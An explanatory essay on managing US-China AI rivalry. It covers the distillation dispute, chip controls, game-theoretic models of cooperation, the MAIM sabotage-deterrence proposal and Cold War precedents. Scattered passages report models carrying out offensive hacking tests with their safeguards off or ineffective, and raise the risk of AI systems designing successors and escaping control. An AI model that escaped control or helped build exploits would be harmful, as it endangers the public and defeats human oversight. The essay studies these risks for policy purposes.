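# Principles for managing AI competition between states: clear rules, recognition of legitimate development, and telling routine practice from genuine risk

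## What are the three principles, and where do they come from?

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and each government suspects the other of doing so unfairly. Xu Ying, a Beijing-based commentator on international affairs, proposes three principles for keeping that competition within bounds: clear rules, mutual recognition of legitimate development, and a willingness to tell routine practice from genuine risk. They appear in *The fallout of US turning a technical term into a geopolitical weapon*, published on 27 April 2026 under the name of CGTN, the international arm of China's state broadcaster.

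Xu was responding to a White House memorandum issued four days earlier. In it, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of copying American AI models by distillation on an industrial scale. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Xu first points out that the technique is common. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and his collaborators popularized it, and engineers everywhere use it to make small, cheap models from large, expensive ones. If learning from outputs is theft, Xu argues, then much of modern science is illegitimate too. Xu attributes the accusation to American unease at China's progress, and warns that "national security" loses its meaning once officials apply it to everyday engineering.

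The three principles appear in a single sentence near the end. Xu doesn't define any of the terms, give an example of a clear rule, or say who would decide whether a practice was routine.

This is advocacy for one side of a dispute. CGTN belongs to the Chinese state, and Xu doesn't mention the hardest part of the American complaint to answer. Kratsios had objected to proxy accounts and evasion techniques as well as to distillation. Many laboratories do distil models, but it doesn't follow that many of them do it through proxy accounts.

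The formula is still worth examining, because it doesn't depend on Xu being right about distillation and it applies to China as readily as to the United States. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that in 2026 China's national vulnerability database announced what it called a backdoor in Claude, the model made by the American company Anthropic, and that the Chinese company Alibaba then barred its staff from using Claude. An American commentator could have asked of that episode what Xu asked of the memorandum.

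### The American version of the distinction

US officials also say they separate ordinary technique from abuse. Kratsios's office, MeriTalk reported, called distillation a "vital part" of the competitive AI ecosystem in the memorandum that Xu attacked, and condemned only efforts that undermine American research. A Chinese critique of the memorandum, Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), acknowledges that Kratsios accepted "legitimate" distillation. It adds that Anthropic had called the method legitimate in the same announcement in which the company accused three Chinese laboratories of abusing it.

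Kratsios repeated the point in July. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes him praising "legitimate AI distillation" that produces smaller, more efficient models, and calling "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" unacceptable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in the same week that sanctions would be an option when Chinese firms crossed the line into theft. On the American account, then, some distillation is unacceptable but most is permitted.

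China's Ministry of Commerce takes a broader view of what is normal. In September the ministry called distillation a common practice and "essentially a neutral technical means", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It added that American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models.

Both governments therefore accept that routine practice deserves protection, but they disagree about what counts as routine. The Americans sort cases by how a company obtained the outputs, how many it took and why it wanted them. The ministry looks at the technique, which is the same in every case. Neither position is complete. Xu grants that concerns about intellectual property and unfair practices deserve an answer, but the ministry's statement, as Xinhua reported it, names no kind of distillation that would be wrong. The American category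 is vague because "large-scale" sets no numerical threshold and "covert" might cover anything from a forged identity to an account bought from a reseller. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* points out that a compromise would need agreement on which activities are improper, and on how to gather evidence and confirm that extraction took place.

### Where the wording comes from

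The idea of managing a rivalry, instead of ending or winning it, predates the quarrel over distillation. Kevin Rudd, a former prime minister of Australia and a specialist on China, argued for "managed strategic competition" in a 2021 essay in *Foreign Affairs* and in his 2022 book *The Avoidable War*. He wanted the United States and China to settle where each other's red lines lay, for example on Taiwan and cyberattacks. They would then compete hard in economics, technology and ideas, each still trying to come out ahead, and cooperate where their interests overlapped. Xu doesn't cite Rudd, but "mutual recognition of legitimate development" is close to the open technological race Rudd had in mind.

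The Biden administration used the term "guardrails". In November 2021 President Biden told Xi Jinping that the two countries needed common-sense guardrails to keep competition from veering into conflict. Chinese officials distrusted the term. Qin Gang, then foreign minister, said in March 2023 that in practice American guardrails meant China must not respond when others slandered or attacked it. It is therefore a little surprising that a commentator for Chinese state media wrote that "competition in AI" is "best managed" through rules, which is much closer to Rudd's and Biden's language than to Qin's.

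Qin's suspicion had some basis. The officials who spoke of guardrails were also tightening export controls, which are national rules that forbid sending listed goods or technology abroad or require a licence to do so. In October 2022 the Commerce Department made it difficult for China to obtain semiconductors and the equipment for making them. Observer Research Foundation's *China's Pushback Against the U.S* (2025) pairs these measures with a remark by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, that the United States should "maintain as large of a lead as possible". Sullivan described the policy as a small yard with a high fence, meaning strict control over a short list of technologies. The limits of that list have been hard to set. The Asia Society notes that fixed technical limits soon fall behind the products on sale, and regulators have had to adjust them repeatedly.

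Chinese diplomats routinely complain that Washington overstretches the concept of national security. Xu borrows a version of this complaint from Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador to the United States, who said that national security is not a "catch-all basket" into which anyone may toss anything. Xu's example of garlic in the basket has a real precedent. In December 2023 Rick Scott, a US senator from Florida, asked the Commerce Department to investigate Chinese garlic as a security threat. By September 2026 Chinese officials were also making the complaint about AI. Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* quotes the Chinese Commerce Ministry's objection that Washington, by having security agencies make the distillation accusation, was tying the interests of individual companies to national security.

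American thinking has changed since Rudd and Biden. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, the legal scholar Werbach (2025) writes that the Biden administration saw AI as a race that a country could lead without necessarily winning, whereas the Trump administration holds that the United States can and should win it. In Werbach's reading, Xi talks about taking the lead and gaining advantages, which is closer to Biden's view than to Trump's. The difference matters for all three principles because a government that expects to compete for decades has a use for lasting rules, while one that expects to win outright may see them as a delay.

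### What the two countries are competing over

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Building one takes an enormous amount of compute, the computing work that goes into training or running a model, which engineers usually count in operations. Specialised chips do this work, and the best-known supplier, Nvidia, is American. This lets the US government limit access to them, and since 2022 it has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. Some firms get around the restriction. The Straits Times reports several American investigations into chip smuggling, and complaints from members of Congress that Chinese firms rent computing power in other countries, so the chips never have to enter China.

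Companies offer their models to the public in two main ways. The leading American developers mostly keep their best models on their own servers and sell access through an interface. A customer's program sends in a question and gets back an answer, but the customer never holds the model. The seller can cut off a customer who breaks its terms, but it can't easily stop someone with many accounts from collecting answers, which are what distillation uses to train another model.

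The main Chinese developers more often release open-weight models, which means they publish the trained parameters (the numbers set by training) so that anyone can run and modify the models. Publication is hard to undo, because sanctions and policy changes can't bring back copies that people have already downloaded. It also spreads Chinese models through the American economy. In November 2026, just after the US government ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, Global Times reported that Microsoft and Amazon both offer Chinese models on their cloud services.

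AI is also a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. A chip that trains a customer-service assistant can also train a system that finds weaknesses in an enemy's networks. At least seven Chinese university laboratories that support the armed forces have tried to obtain advanced Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times. American export controls are partly meant to stop such purchases. "Legitimate development" is hard to identify because the same chips are widely used for ordinary commercial work.

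The American companies that matter most here are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make the Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The Chinese companies are those that three US security agencies accused by name in September 2026. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, Alibaba makes Qwen and Z.AI makes GLM.

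### How far apart the models stand

American models led in late 2026, though by how much depends on the measure. The gap looked small in July, when Artificial Analysis (2026), which combines many test results into a single score, placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 within three points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then the leader, at roughly a third of the cost per task. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind their competitors, as export controls and a crackdown on distillation hampered the laboratories.

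Other rankings put the two countries almost level. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* describes an October analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on a set of tests called LiveBench and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. The same analysts had put the gap at 15% earlier in the year. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that Stanford University's annual AI Index called the performance gap "effectively closed", based on a 2.7% American lead in March. Global Times was still citing the 2.7% figure in November.

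Estimates in months are easier to compare, and they are close together. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025, as NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind and that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cautions that the centre probably has a political agenda, and that independent measurements showed a steady gap. Half a year, give or take a few months, seems the safest estimate. It is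 compatible with a 3% difference in test scores, because two models can answer nearly all the same questions correctly even when one was released much later.

The gap is wider in hacking, the field that security officials worry about most. In July the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser, measuring how far each model got towards a working attack. Kimi K3 averaged 32.2%, against 76.2% for the leading American models, which were tested with their safeguards switched off. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also describes a simulated break-in to a company network, which Kimi K3 completed in one attempt out of ten. Kimi K3's own safeguards blocked none of this work.

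American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 20 times the disclosed Chinese figure, although the Stanford researchers warn that their count misses much Chinese state funding. China has the advantage on price. Global Times puts DeepSeek V4 Pro at $3.96 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), compared with $20 for Claude Opus 5.5.

The American lead is only about half a year, so American officials can treat every copied capability as a real loss, but it is long enough that they can hope to keep it with controls. Chinese officials describe the same controls as an attempt to suppress a competitor. Clear rules would require a state to announce in advance which conduct it will punish, in terms that a rival's engineers could apply to their own work. Mutual recognition would require it to let a rival build powerful AI, and sell it cheaply, without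 treating that success as an offence. Telling routine practice from genuine risk would require it to examine each case before calling it a threat, and to withdraw the charge if the conduct turned out to be ordinary.

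## Why would rival states accept rules for competing in AI?

A state that keeps an agreement while its rival secretly breaks it may end up worse off than if it had never signed. This makes governments wary of rules even when both sides would gain from them. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained why good intentions don't remove the problem. He defined the security dilemma as the fact that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. For example, a country that builds a navy to protect its merchant ships also alarms other coastal countries.

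Jervis used the naval contest between Britain and Germany before the First World War as an example. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its sea lanes open, but that fleet could also seize German colonies and trade. When Germany began building a powerful navy, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thought Grey was half right. He agreed that the German navy was a weapon against Britain, but thought the British often overlooked how threatening their own fleet looked to Germany.

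American chip controls produce a similar effect, and when Chinese firms respond by smuggling chips, they give Washington another reason for the controls. Jervis noticed that governments often make this worse by treating a complaint as evidence of guilt. In 1949 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told senators that the NATO treaty was aimed only at aggressors, and that any country that felt threatened by it should remember the Bible's warning about the guilty who flee when nobody pursues them. Governments can also make the opposite mistake. In the 1930s British leaders treated Hitler as a man with limited, legitimate grievances, and Jervis held that this policy helped destroy Europe.

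### What it takes for a rule to last

Suppose two states agree not to break into each other's AI laboratories. The table shows what state A gets in each round, and state B's position is the mirror image. The numbers come from *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981), by the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton.

| | B keeps the rule | B breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
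| A keeps the rule | 3 | 0 |
| A breaks the rule | 5 | 1 |

If the states play this Prisoner's Dilemma only once, A does better by breaking the rule whatever B does. A gets 5 instead of 3 if B keeps the rule, and 1 instead of 0 if B breaks it. B reasons the same way, so both break the rule and get 1 each when they could have had 3.

Rival states can have reason to keep the rule if they face the same choice repeatedly. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a point received in the next round. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is lower for a government that is impatient or doubts there will be a next round. Suppose B responds to any breach by breaking the rule in every later round. If A keeps the rule, it gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which equals 3/(1−δ). If A breaks it, A gets 5 at once and 1 in every later round, which equals 5 + δ/(1−δ). Keeping the rule is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1−δ)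 + δ, that is, when δ ≥ 0.5.

Game theorists write the four payoffs as T for the temptation to cheat (5), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual punishment (1) and S for the cheated party (0). The general condition is δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P). S doesn't appear because the calculation assumes that B will keep the rule as long as A does. Real governments can't assume that, and Jervis thought fear of ending up with S drives the security dilemma more than anything else.

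Axelrod (2000) describes a milder policy than permanent punishment, called tit for tat, in which a player cooperates at first and then copies whatever the other player did last. Against this policy, a player can cheat once for 5, accept 0 in the next round, and then return to mutual cooperation. Cooperating in both rounds, for 3 each, is worth at least as much only if δ is at least 2/3, so the milder punishment works only on governments that care more about the future than permanent punishment requires.

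Copying also goes badly wrong after a mistake. Suppose both states keep the rule in round 1, but A wrongly concludes that B broke in.

| Round | A | B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keeps | keeps | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | breaks | keeps | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | keeps | breaks | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | breaks | keeps | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | keeps | breaks | 0 | 5 |

The retaliation never stops, and each state now averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A second mistake can lower the scores further. If B wrongly believes that A broke the rule in round 3, both states break it from round 4 on and each score 1 point a round.

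A could end the feud by not retaliating for the injury it suffered in round 3. It would score 2 points fewer in round 4 and 3 more in round 5 than if it retaliated. But A believes that B has now cheated twice, while B knows that it did nothing in round 1, so neither government is likely to feel it owes the other a concession. Xu's third principle, distinguishing routine practice from genuine risk, is valuable mainly because avoiding the first false accusation is much easier than ending the retaliation.

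### Staying ahead

A government confident of keeping a long lead might decide it doesn't need its rival's cooperation. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is close to this view. It combines tighter enforcement of chip controls with a drive to sell American AI abroad, a pairing that the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) calls "protect and promote".

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for a lead at greater length. The company, which would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, wants the United States to stop chip smuggling, end Chinese firms' use of restricted chips in foreign data centres, and punish large-scale covert distillation. It believes these measures might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Its main evidence is the gap in compute. It cites a projection that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia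 in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

Anthropic's safety argument is more interesting than its argument about power because it appeals even to people who dislike the rivalry. Anthropic argues that if Chinese laboratories are only just behind, companies in both countries will rush out new models with less testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of losing ground. With a comfortable lead, the United States could be careful and negotiate on safety from a position of strength. Anthropic also points to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and combines software flaws on its own. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had a defence.

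Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticised the paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. His main objection is that a two-year window for securing the lead makes little sense, because electricity took decades to change armies and he found similarly slow adoption for more than ten other general-purpose technologies. This is probably the weakest part of his critique, since Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Ding allows that AI might spread faster than earlier technologies if it starts to improve itself, though he expects organisations to adapt slowly even then.

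Ding's objections about safety are harder to answer. He argues that tighter chip controls make China less willing to cooperate and could spoil the promising idea of building monitoring into chips to check compliance with an agreement. He also doubts that a large lead makes anyone careful. He cites a mathematical model of AI races by Armstrong and colleagues in which, when each team knows only its own progress, extra competitors increase the danger at low levels of capability and reduce it at high ones. Even with a lead over China, American companies would still be racing one another.

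The American lead in AI also has to look harmless to China. Jervis warned that a state that makes itself invulnerable by becoming much stronger than others is then in a position to exploit them, and that they will arm in response. Anthropic describes an overwhelming American advantage as a deterrent to aggression, but Chinese planners have no particular reason to find that reassuring.

### Threatening sabotage

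In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy. Each great power would threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed about to produce superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks.

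Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a state with sole control of superintelligence could invent weapons fast enough to dominate everyone else, perhaps by cancelling out their nuclear arsenals. Its rivals couldn't rely on its promises, so they would want to stop it. They would also be able to, because the data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground, laboratory security is poor, and the supply chain for chips is fragile. Sabotage would start with covert interference and cyberattacks, with physical strikes as the last resort. The clearest trigger would be a project in which AI systems design their own successors without human researchers. Sabotage comes before the disaster, unlike nuclear retaliation, so it works even if nobody can prove who did it.

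Three researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, replied within days. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) called the policy "unilateral and coercive" and doubted that it would deter rivals. They argued that a state would lose its programme whether it gave it up or had it sabotaged, so it might as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that bidding for total dominance is coercive and that sabotage is self-defence. They add that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a determined rival, which would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less dangerous methods.

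In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, describes a different weakness. Progress towards automated research is gradual, so a rival can edge forward without plainly crossing a line. Sabotage may only cause delay. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected about 11% of the machines it could have reached. MIRI also finds the reasoning circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspection, but without inspection nobody knows when to carry out the threat. MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, around chip factories and concentrations of compute, which are easier to see.

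A state that can't clearly observe its rival's AI work may also attack the wrong thing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that a government could miss a real breakthrough, or mistake normal activity for a threat and sabotage it needlessly. The second error repeats the false accusation of round 1, except that A now responds by attacking a data centre. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better security at the laboratories could make cyberattacks useless and leave missiles as the only threat, which would be dangerously unstable.

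In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimated the chance that the proposal would work, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, 60% that it would then delay the American programme by at least six months, and 60% that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. These figures are one analyst's guesses, but they show that the proposal depends on several uncertain steps.

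Hendrycks and Khoja want talks about red lines, inspection of data centres and mutual transparency, and they think deterrence through the threat of sabotage would make rivals accept these measures. In this form, MAIM is a set of rules backed by a threat, and the disagreement with its critics is mostly about whether the threat makes the rules more or less stable.

### Agreeing rules

Rival states are more likely to accept rules if being cheated would do them less harm. Jervis recommended inspection, which gives warning of a breach, and splitting a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that neither side loses much if the other defects. It also helps if defensive equipment looks different from offensive equipment, a property called distinguishability. A state that can survive being cheated doesn't have to react to every ambiguous sign.

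RAND's more recent proposals build on that last point. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) trace the danger to a belief that the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose reducing this fear by making countries and their AI industries more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. Goldstein and Salib (2025), a philosopher and a law professor, argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that China's success in catching up makes collaboration the rational American policy.

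Rules last because states expect to deal with each other again. A serious objection is that the first state to make a decisive advance in AI might never need anyone's cooperation again. Patell and Guest (2026) describe this problem in detail in *Demonstrating Restraint*. Such a state could ignore the damage to its reputation because nobody could punish it. Its earlier good behaviour would prove little, since a state planning to dominate the world would also behave well until it was ready.

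Suppose that in the payoff example cheating can lead to permanent victory, so that T is 21 instead of 5. Lasting cooperation then requires a discount factor of at least 18/20, or 0.9. If a government values next year at 95% of this year and sees a one-in-ten chance each year of the contest ending for good, its discount factor is 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855. That is high enough under the original payoffs but too low under these. The objection is right that a big enough prize can destroy an agreement between patient governments.

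Patell and Guest consider it uncertain whether AI can give any state a decisive advantage. Delaney notes that a nuclear power can keep its command systems off every network, and that an attempt to disable its arsenal would probably leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. These arguments have limited force because governments act on what they fear, and Delaney himself thinks China would probably expect the worst.

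Victory might also be temporary. RAND researchers argued in July 2026 that countries that lose the race to advanced AI could overtake the winner later by managing its risks better. Even Anthropic, which emphasizes the next two years, says the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. If the loser can catch up, the winner has a reason to keep its promises of restraint. Patell and Guest point out that those promises would then have to hold only until the balance changed.

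Patell and Guest also look for promises that a dominant state couldn't easily break. It might place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it attacked a rival's sovereignty, or train its AI systems to refuse to help with such an attack. But the assets would have to be worth more to it than the gains from domination, and nobody yet knows how to make a model refuse reliably, let alone prove to a foreign government that no other model exists that would help. Patell and Guest accept that reassurance is difficult where a rival is certain of American dominance, but think it more feasible where the rival has doubts.

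The best reply is that the two countries share some dangers. Hendrycks and Khoja, who are not optimistic about cooperation, stress that AI systems designing their own successors might escape everyone's control, in which case the state that cheated would suffer along with its rival. Suppose any race, by one state or both, carries a one-in-four chance of an accident that costs each of them 10 points. That expected loss takes 2.5 off every payoff except the reward for mutual restraint. Cheating on a cooperating rival now yields 2.5, while cooperating with it still yields 3, so a state that trusts its rival to cooperate has no reason to cheat, even in a single round.

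Jervis called this kind of game a Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who will catch a stag if they all stay at their posts and lose it if one of them runs after a rabbit. Trust is still necessary, because with these numbers a state should keep the rule only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to keep it too. Both governments also have to believe in the danger. Delaney reports that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that current methods will lead to superintelligence, which would make them less afraid of an American victory but also less afraid of an accident.

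Non-state actors give the two governments a more immediate common interest. Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, and a terrorist who used one to make a pathogen would endanger Chinese and American cities alike. The two governments could agree to keep such help from terrorists without giving up the race, and neither could win it by breaking the agreement. The same is true of many modest rules, such as a duty to present evidence before accusing a foreign laboratory of theft. The prospect of a final victory is a strong argument against relying on a treaty to stop superintelligence, but a much weaker one against rules that a state would gain little by breaking.

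## What makes a rule between rivals clear enough to work?

Unlike players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, governments have to work out for themselves what counts as breaking a rule, and they sometimes discover only in a crisis that they never did. A rule between rivals is more likely to work if both sides interpret it the same way, each can see when the other breaks it, and they have a forum for disputes over whether a breach happened.

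Agreements of this sort mostly contain five kinds of rule, including declarations of principle, lists and thresholds. A declaration of principle commits the parties to an aim, such as restraint, without specifying which acts would violate it. Governments find it easy to sign, but it works only if they already agree on what it means or let somebody decide how it applies to particular cases. A list names the goods or acts that a rule covers, as American export controls do with chips, and someone has to keep it up to date. A threshold rule applies once a measured quantity passes a set number, and regulators have used compute as that quantity for AI. The parties need to agree on how to measure it, and the number must still track the danger after the technology has changed.

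A conduct rule covers observable behaviour, such as how ships approach each other, regardless of equipment or intention. It needs witnesses, preferably on both sides. A purpose test permits or forbids an activity according to what it is for. The chemical and biological weapons treaties treat toxic chemicals and germs this way. Outsiders have to infer the purpose, so the parties need inspections or some other way to demand an explanation.

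| Kind of rule | Do both sides read it alike? | Can they see a breach? | What they argue about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of principle | Often not | Only a flagrant one | What the words meant |
| List | Usually, until a new product appears | Yes, if the goods are hard to hide | Whether an item belongs on it |
| Threshold rule | Yes, if they measure in the same way | Depends on the quantity | The measurement, and whether the number is still right |
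| Conduct rule | Usually | Yes, when both are present | Who did what |
| Purpose test | In the abstract, but not always in a given case | Rarely from outside | Intention |

None of the five determines who settles a dispute. Great powers rarely accept a judge, so they either set up a standing body on which both sit or have no such body. The United States and the Soviet Union tried both in a single week of May 1972.

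### Unilateral advantage

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles of Mutual Relations in Moscow on 29 May. In the second of its twelve articles, reproduced in the American Presidency Project's *Basic Principles of Relations*, the two governments agreed that "efforts to obtain unilateral advantage at the expense of the other" were inconsistent with avoiding confrontation and nuclear war. They didn't define an advantage or explain what made one unilateral. They promised joint commissions to make their cooperation permanent, but no procedure for hearing a complaint. According to American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy*, the Soviet side drafted the declaration and the Americans accepted it without significant changes, which may be why the undefined terms stayed in.

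Georgi Arbatov, the director of the Soviet institute for the study of the United States, set out Moscow's reading the following February in *On Soviet-American Relations* (1973). He treated peaceful coexistence as the document's most important principle and welcomed the clause on unilateral advantage as a contrast to the American belief in "military superiority" and "positions of strength". On this reading, the United States had agreed to stop trying to stay ahead, but the Soviet Union hadn't agreed to stop supporting its friends abroad. Arbatov wrote that dealings with capitalist countries would "remain relations of struggle", however well détente went.

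Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger instead hoped the clause would discourage Moscow from exploiting conflicts in the Middle East, Africa and Asia. The political scientist Alexander George studied the episode as an experiment in preventing crises. In *Managing U.S.-Soviet Rivalry*, George (1983) called the document in part a pseudo-agreement, because its wording falsely suggested that the two powers had settled how they might compete in such places.

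The Basic Principles were tested in October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Quandt (2023), who worked on the Middle East for Nixon's National Security Council, writes that Brezhnev "ineffectually tried to warn against the war" and then gave his Arab allies political and military support once it had started. It is hard to say whether Moscow broke the agreement. The third article required each power to do everything it could to keep such conflicts from arising, and Moscow had not told Washington all it knew. But Brezhnev had warned Nixon in person that June, and Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, made the decision to go to war.

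The end of the fighting was more dangerous. By 24 October Israeli forces had cut off Egypt's Third Army despite a ceasefire. In a letter that the scholar Ofer Israeli quotes, Brezhnev told Nixon that if Washington would not help to stop the violations, Moscow would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally". That night the United States raised the alert level of its forces, including nuclear forces. American officials saw a Soviet attempt to gain a military foothold in the war. Soviet officials saw Washington letting its ally use the truce to improve its position, and afterwards they watched Kissinger run the peace diplomacy largely without them. Each side could fairly accuse the other of seeking "unilateral advantage".

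A sharper clause probably wouldn't have prevented the war, since Sadat hadn't signed the declaration. The vagueness did more harm afterwards, in American politics, because critics of détente could say that Moscow had cheated while Soviet officials could sincerely deny it. Nixon and Kissinger wanted to protect the policy and were reluctant to berate the Soviets in public, so the two governments never had the frank discussion that might have given the clause a meaning. A declaration can still be worth signing for other reasons. Arbatov valued this one mainly because it committed the Americans to peaceful coexistence, which many of them had until recently dismissed as a Communist trick.

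### Rules for ships and aircraft

Four days before the Basic Principles, the US navy secretary, John Warner, and the Soviet naval commander, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Their navies had been shadowing and harassing each other for years. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber made low passes near the carrier Essex in the Norwegian Sea, then crashed, killing its crew.

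The agreement consists almost entirely of rules of conduct. Ships must follow the international rules for avoiding collisions, and a ship watching another must stay far enough away to avoid endangering it. Crews may not simulate attacks by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, or shine searchlights at its bridge. Pilots may not make mock attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them. Captains use agreed signals to tell each other what they are doing, and each government gives several days' notice of exercises that might endanger shipping or aircraft.

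The Soviet negotiators also wanted a threshold rule that set fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft. The Americans resisted, and the two sides passed the idea to a committee, which never settled on figures. A safe distance depends on speed, weather and what the other captain is doing, so a fixed number, though clear, might have been wrong much of the time.

Neither side could overrule the other in a dispute. Naval attachés exchanged reports of incidents, and once a year officers from both navies met privately to review the cases using film and logbooks. They did not have to settle which country's fleet had a right to be there. In autumn 1973, while their governments were quarrelling over Egypt, large American and Soviet fleets spent tense weeks close together in the Mediterranean without firing on each other, although Soviet crews rehearsed attacks on American carriers.

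The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones gave the usual figures in a 1985 article, *A Quiet Success for Arms Control*. American officials counted more than 100 incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 potentially dangerous ones in the year to June 1983. The fall of about 60% is a rough estimate, because these are one side's counts and the definition may not be exactly the same for both periods.

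The agreement was not the only reason incidents fell. Relations were generally better in the 1970s, and the Soviet navy was growing into an ocean-going fleet with more ships of its own to lose. But incidents were still well below their old level in 1983, after détente had collapsed, which suggests that the rules and the annual meetings also helped. The agreement did not cover submerged submarines, and in March 1984 a Soviet one collided with the carrier Kitty Hawk. Nor did it settle the governments' disagreement about the right to sail through Soviet territorial waters, which led Soviet vessels to deliberately bump two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988.

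American and Chinese experience suggests that clear rules are not always enough. In 2014 the two defence ministries signed a memorandum with similar rules for encounters at sea, and they added rules for aircraft a year later. Yet in October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. The most likely explanation is that Beijing objects to American patrols near its coast at all, and so thinks that rules for conducting them safely would legitimise them. The Soviet navy, by contrast, shadowed American fleets all over the world and needed the same protection that it gave.

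### A number that did not last

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed on 26 May 1972, limited defences against the long-range missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union aimed at each other. If neither could block a retaliatory strike, neither would be tempted to attack first. The treaty capped the number of launchers, restricted where each side could put its radars, and set up a Standing Consultative Commission where the two governments could raise complaints.

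Even these precise rules had a weakness, because one exemption depended on a radar's purpose. Early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of the country and face outwards, but radars for tracking objects in space were exempt. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, hundreds of kilometres from any border. The breach was easy to see, but the Soviet government used the exemption to argue for six years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, before admitting the violation in 1989.

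The larger difficulty was the word "strategic", which the negotiators had not defined numerically. Theatre defences, which target shorter-range missiles, remained legal as long as neither side made them able to stop strategic missiles or tested them for that purpose. The missing definition mattered little until Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991 and the United States began work on faster theatre interceptors. It was then unclear whether a fast interceptor still counted as a theatre weapon.

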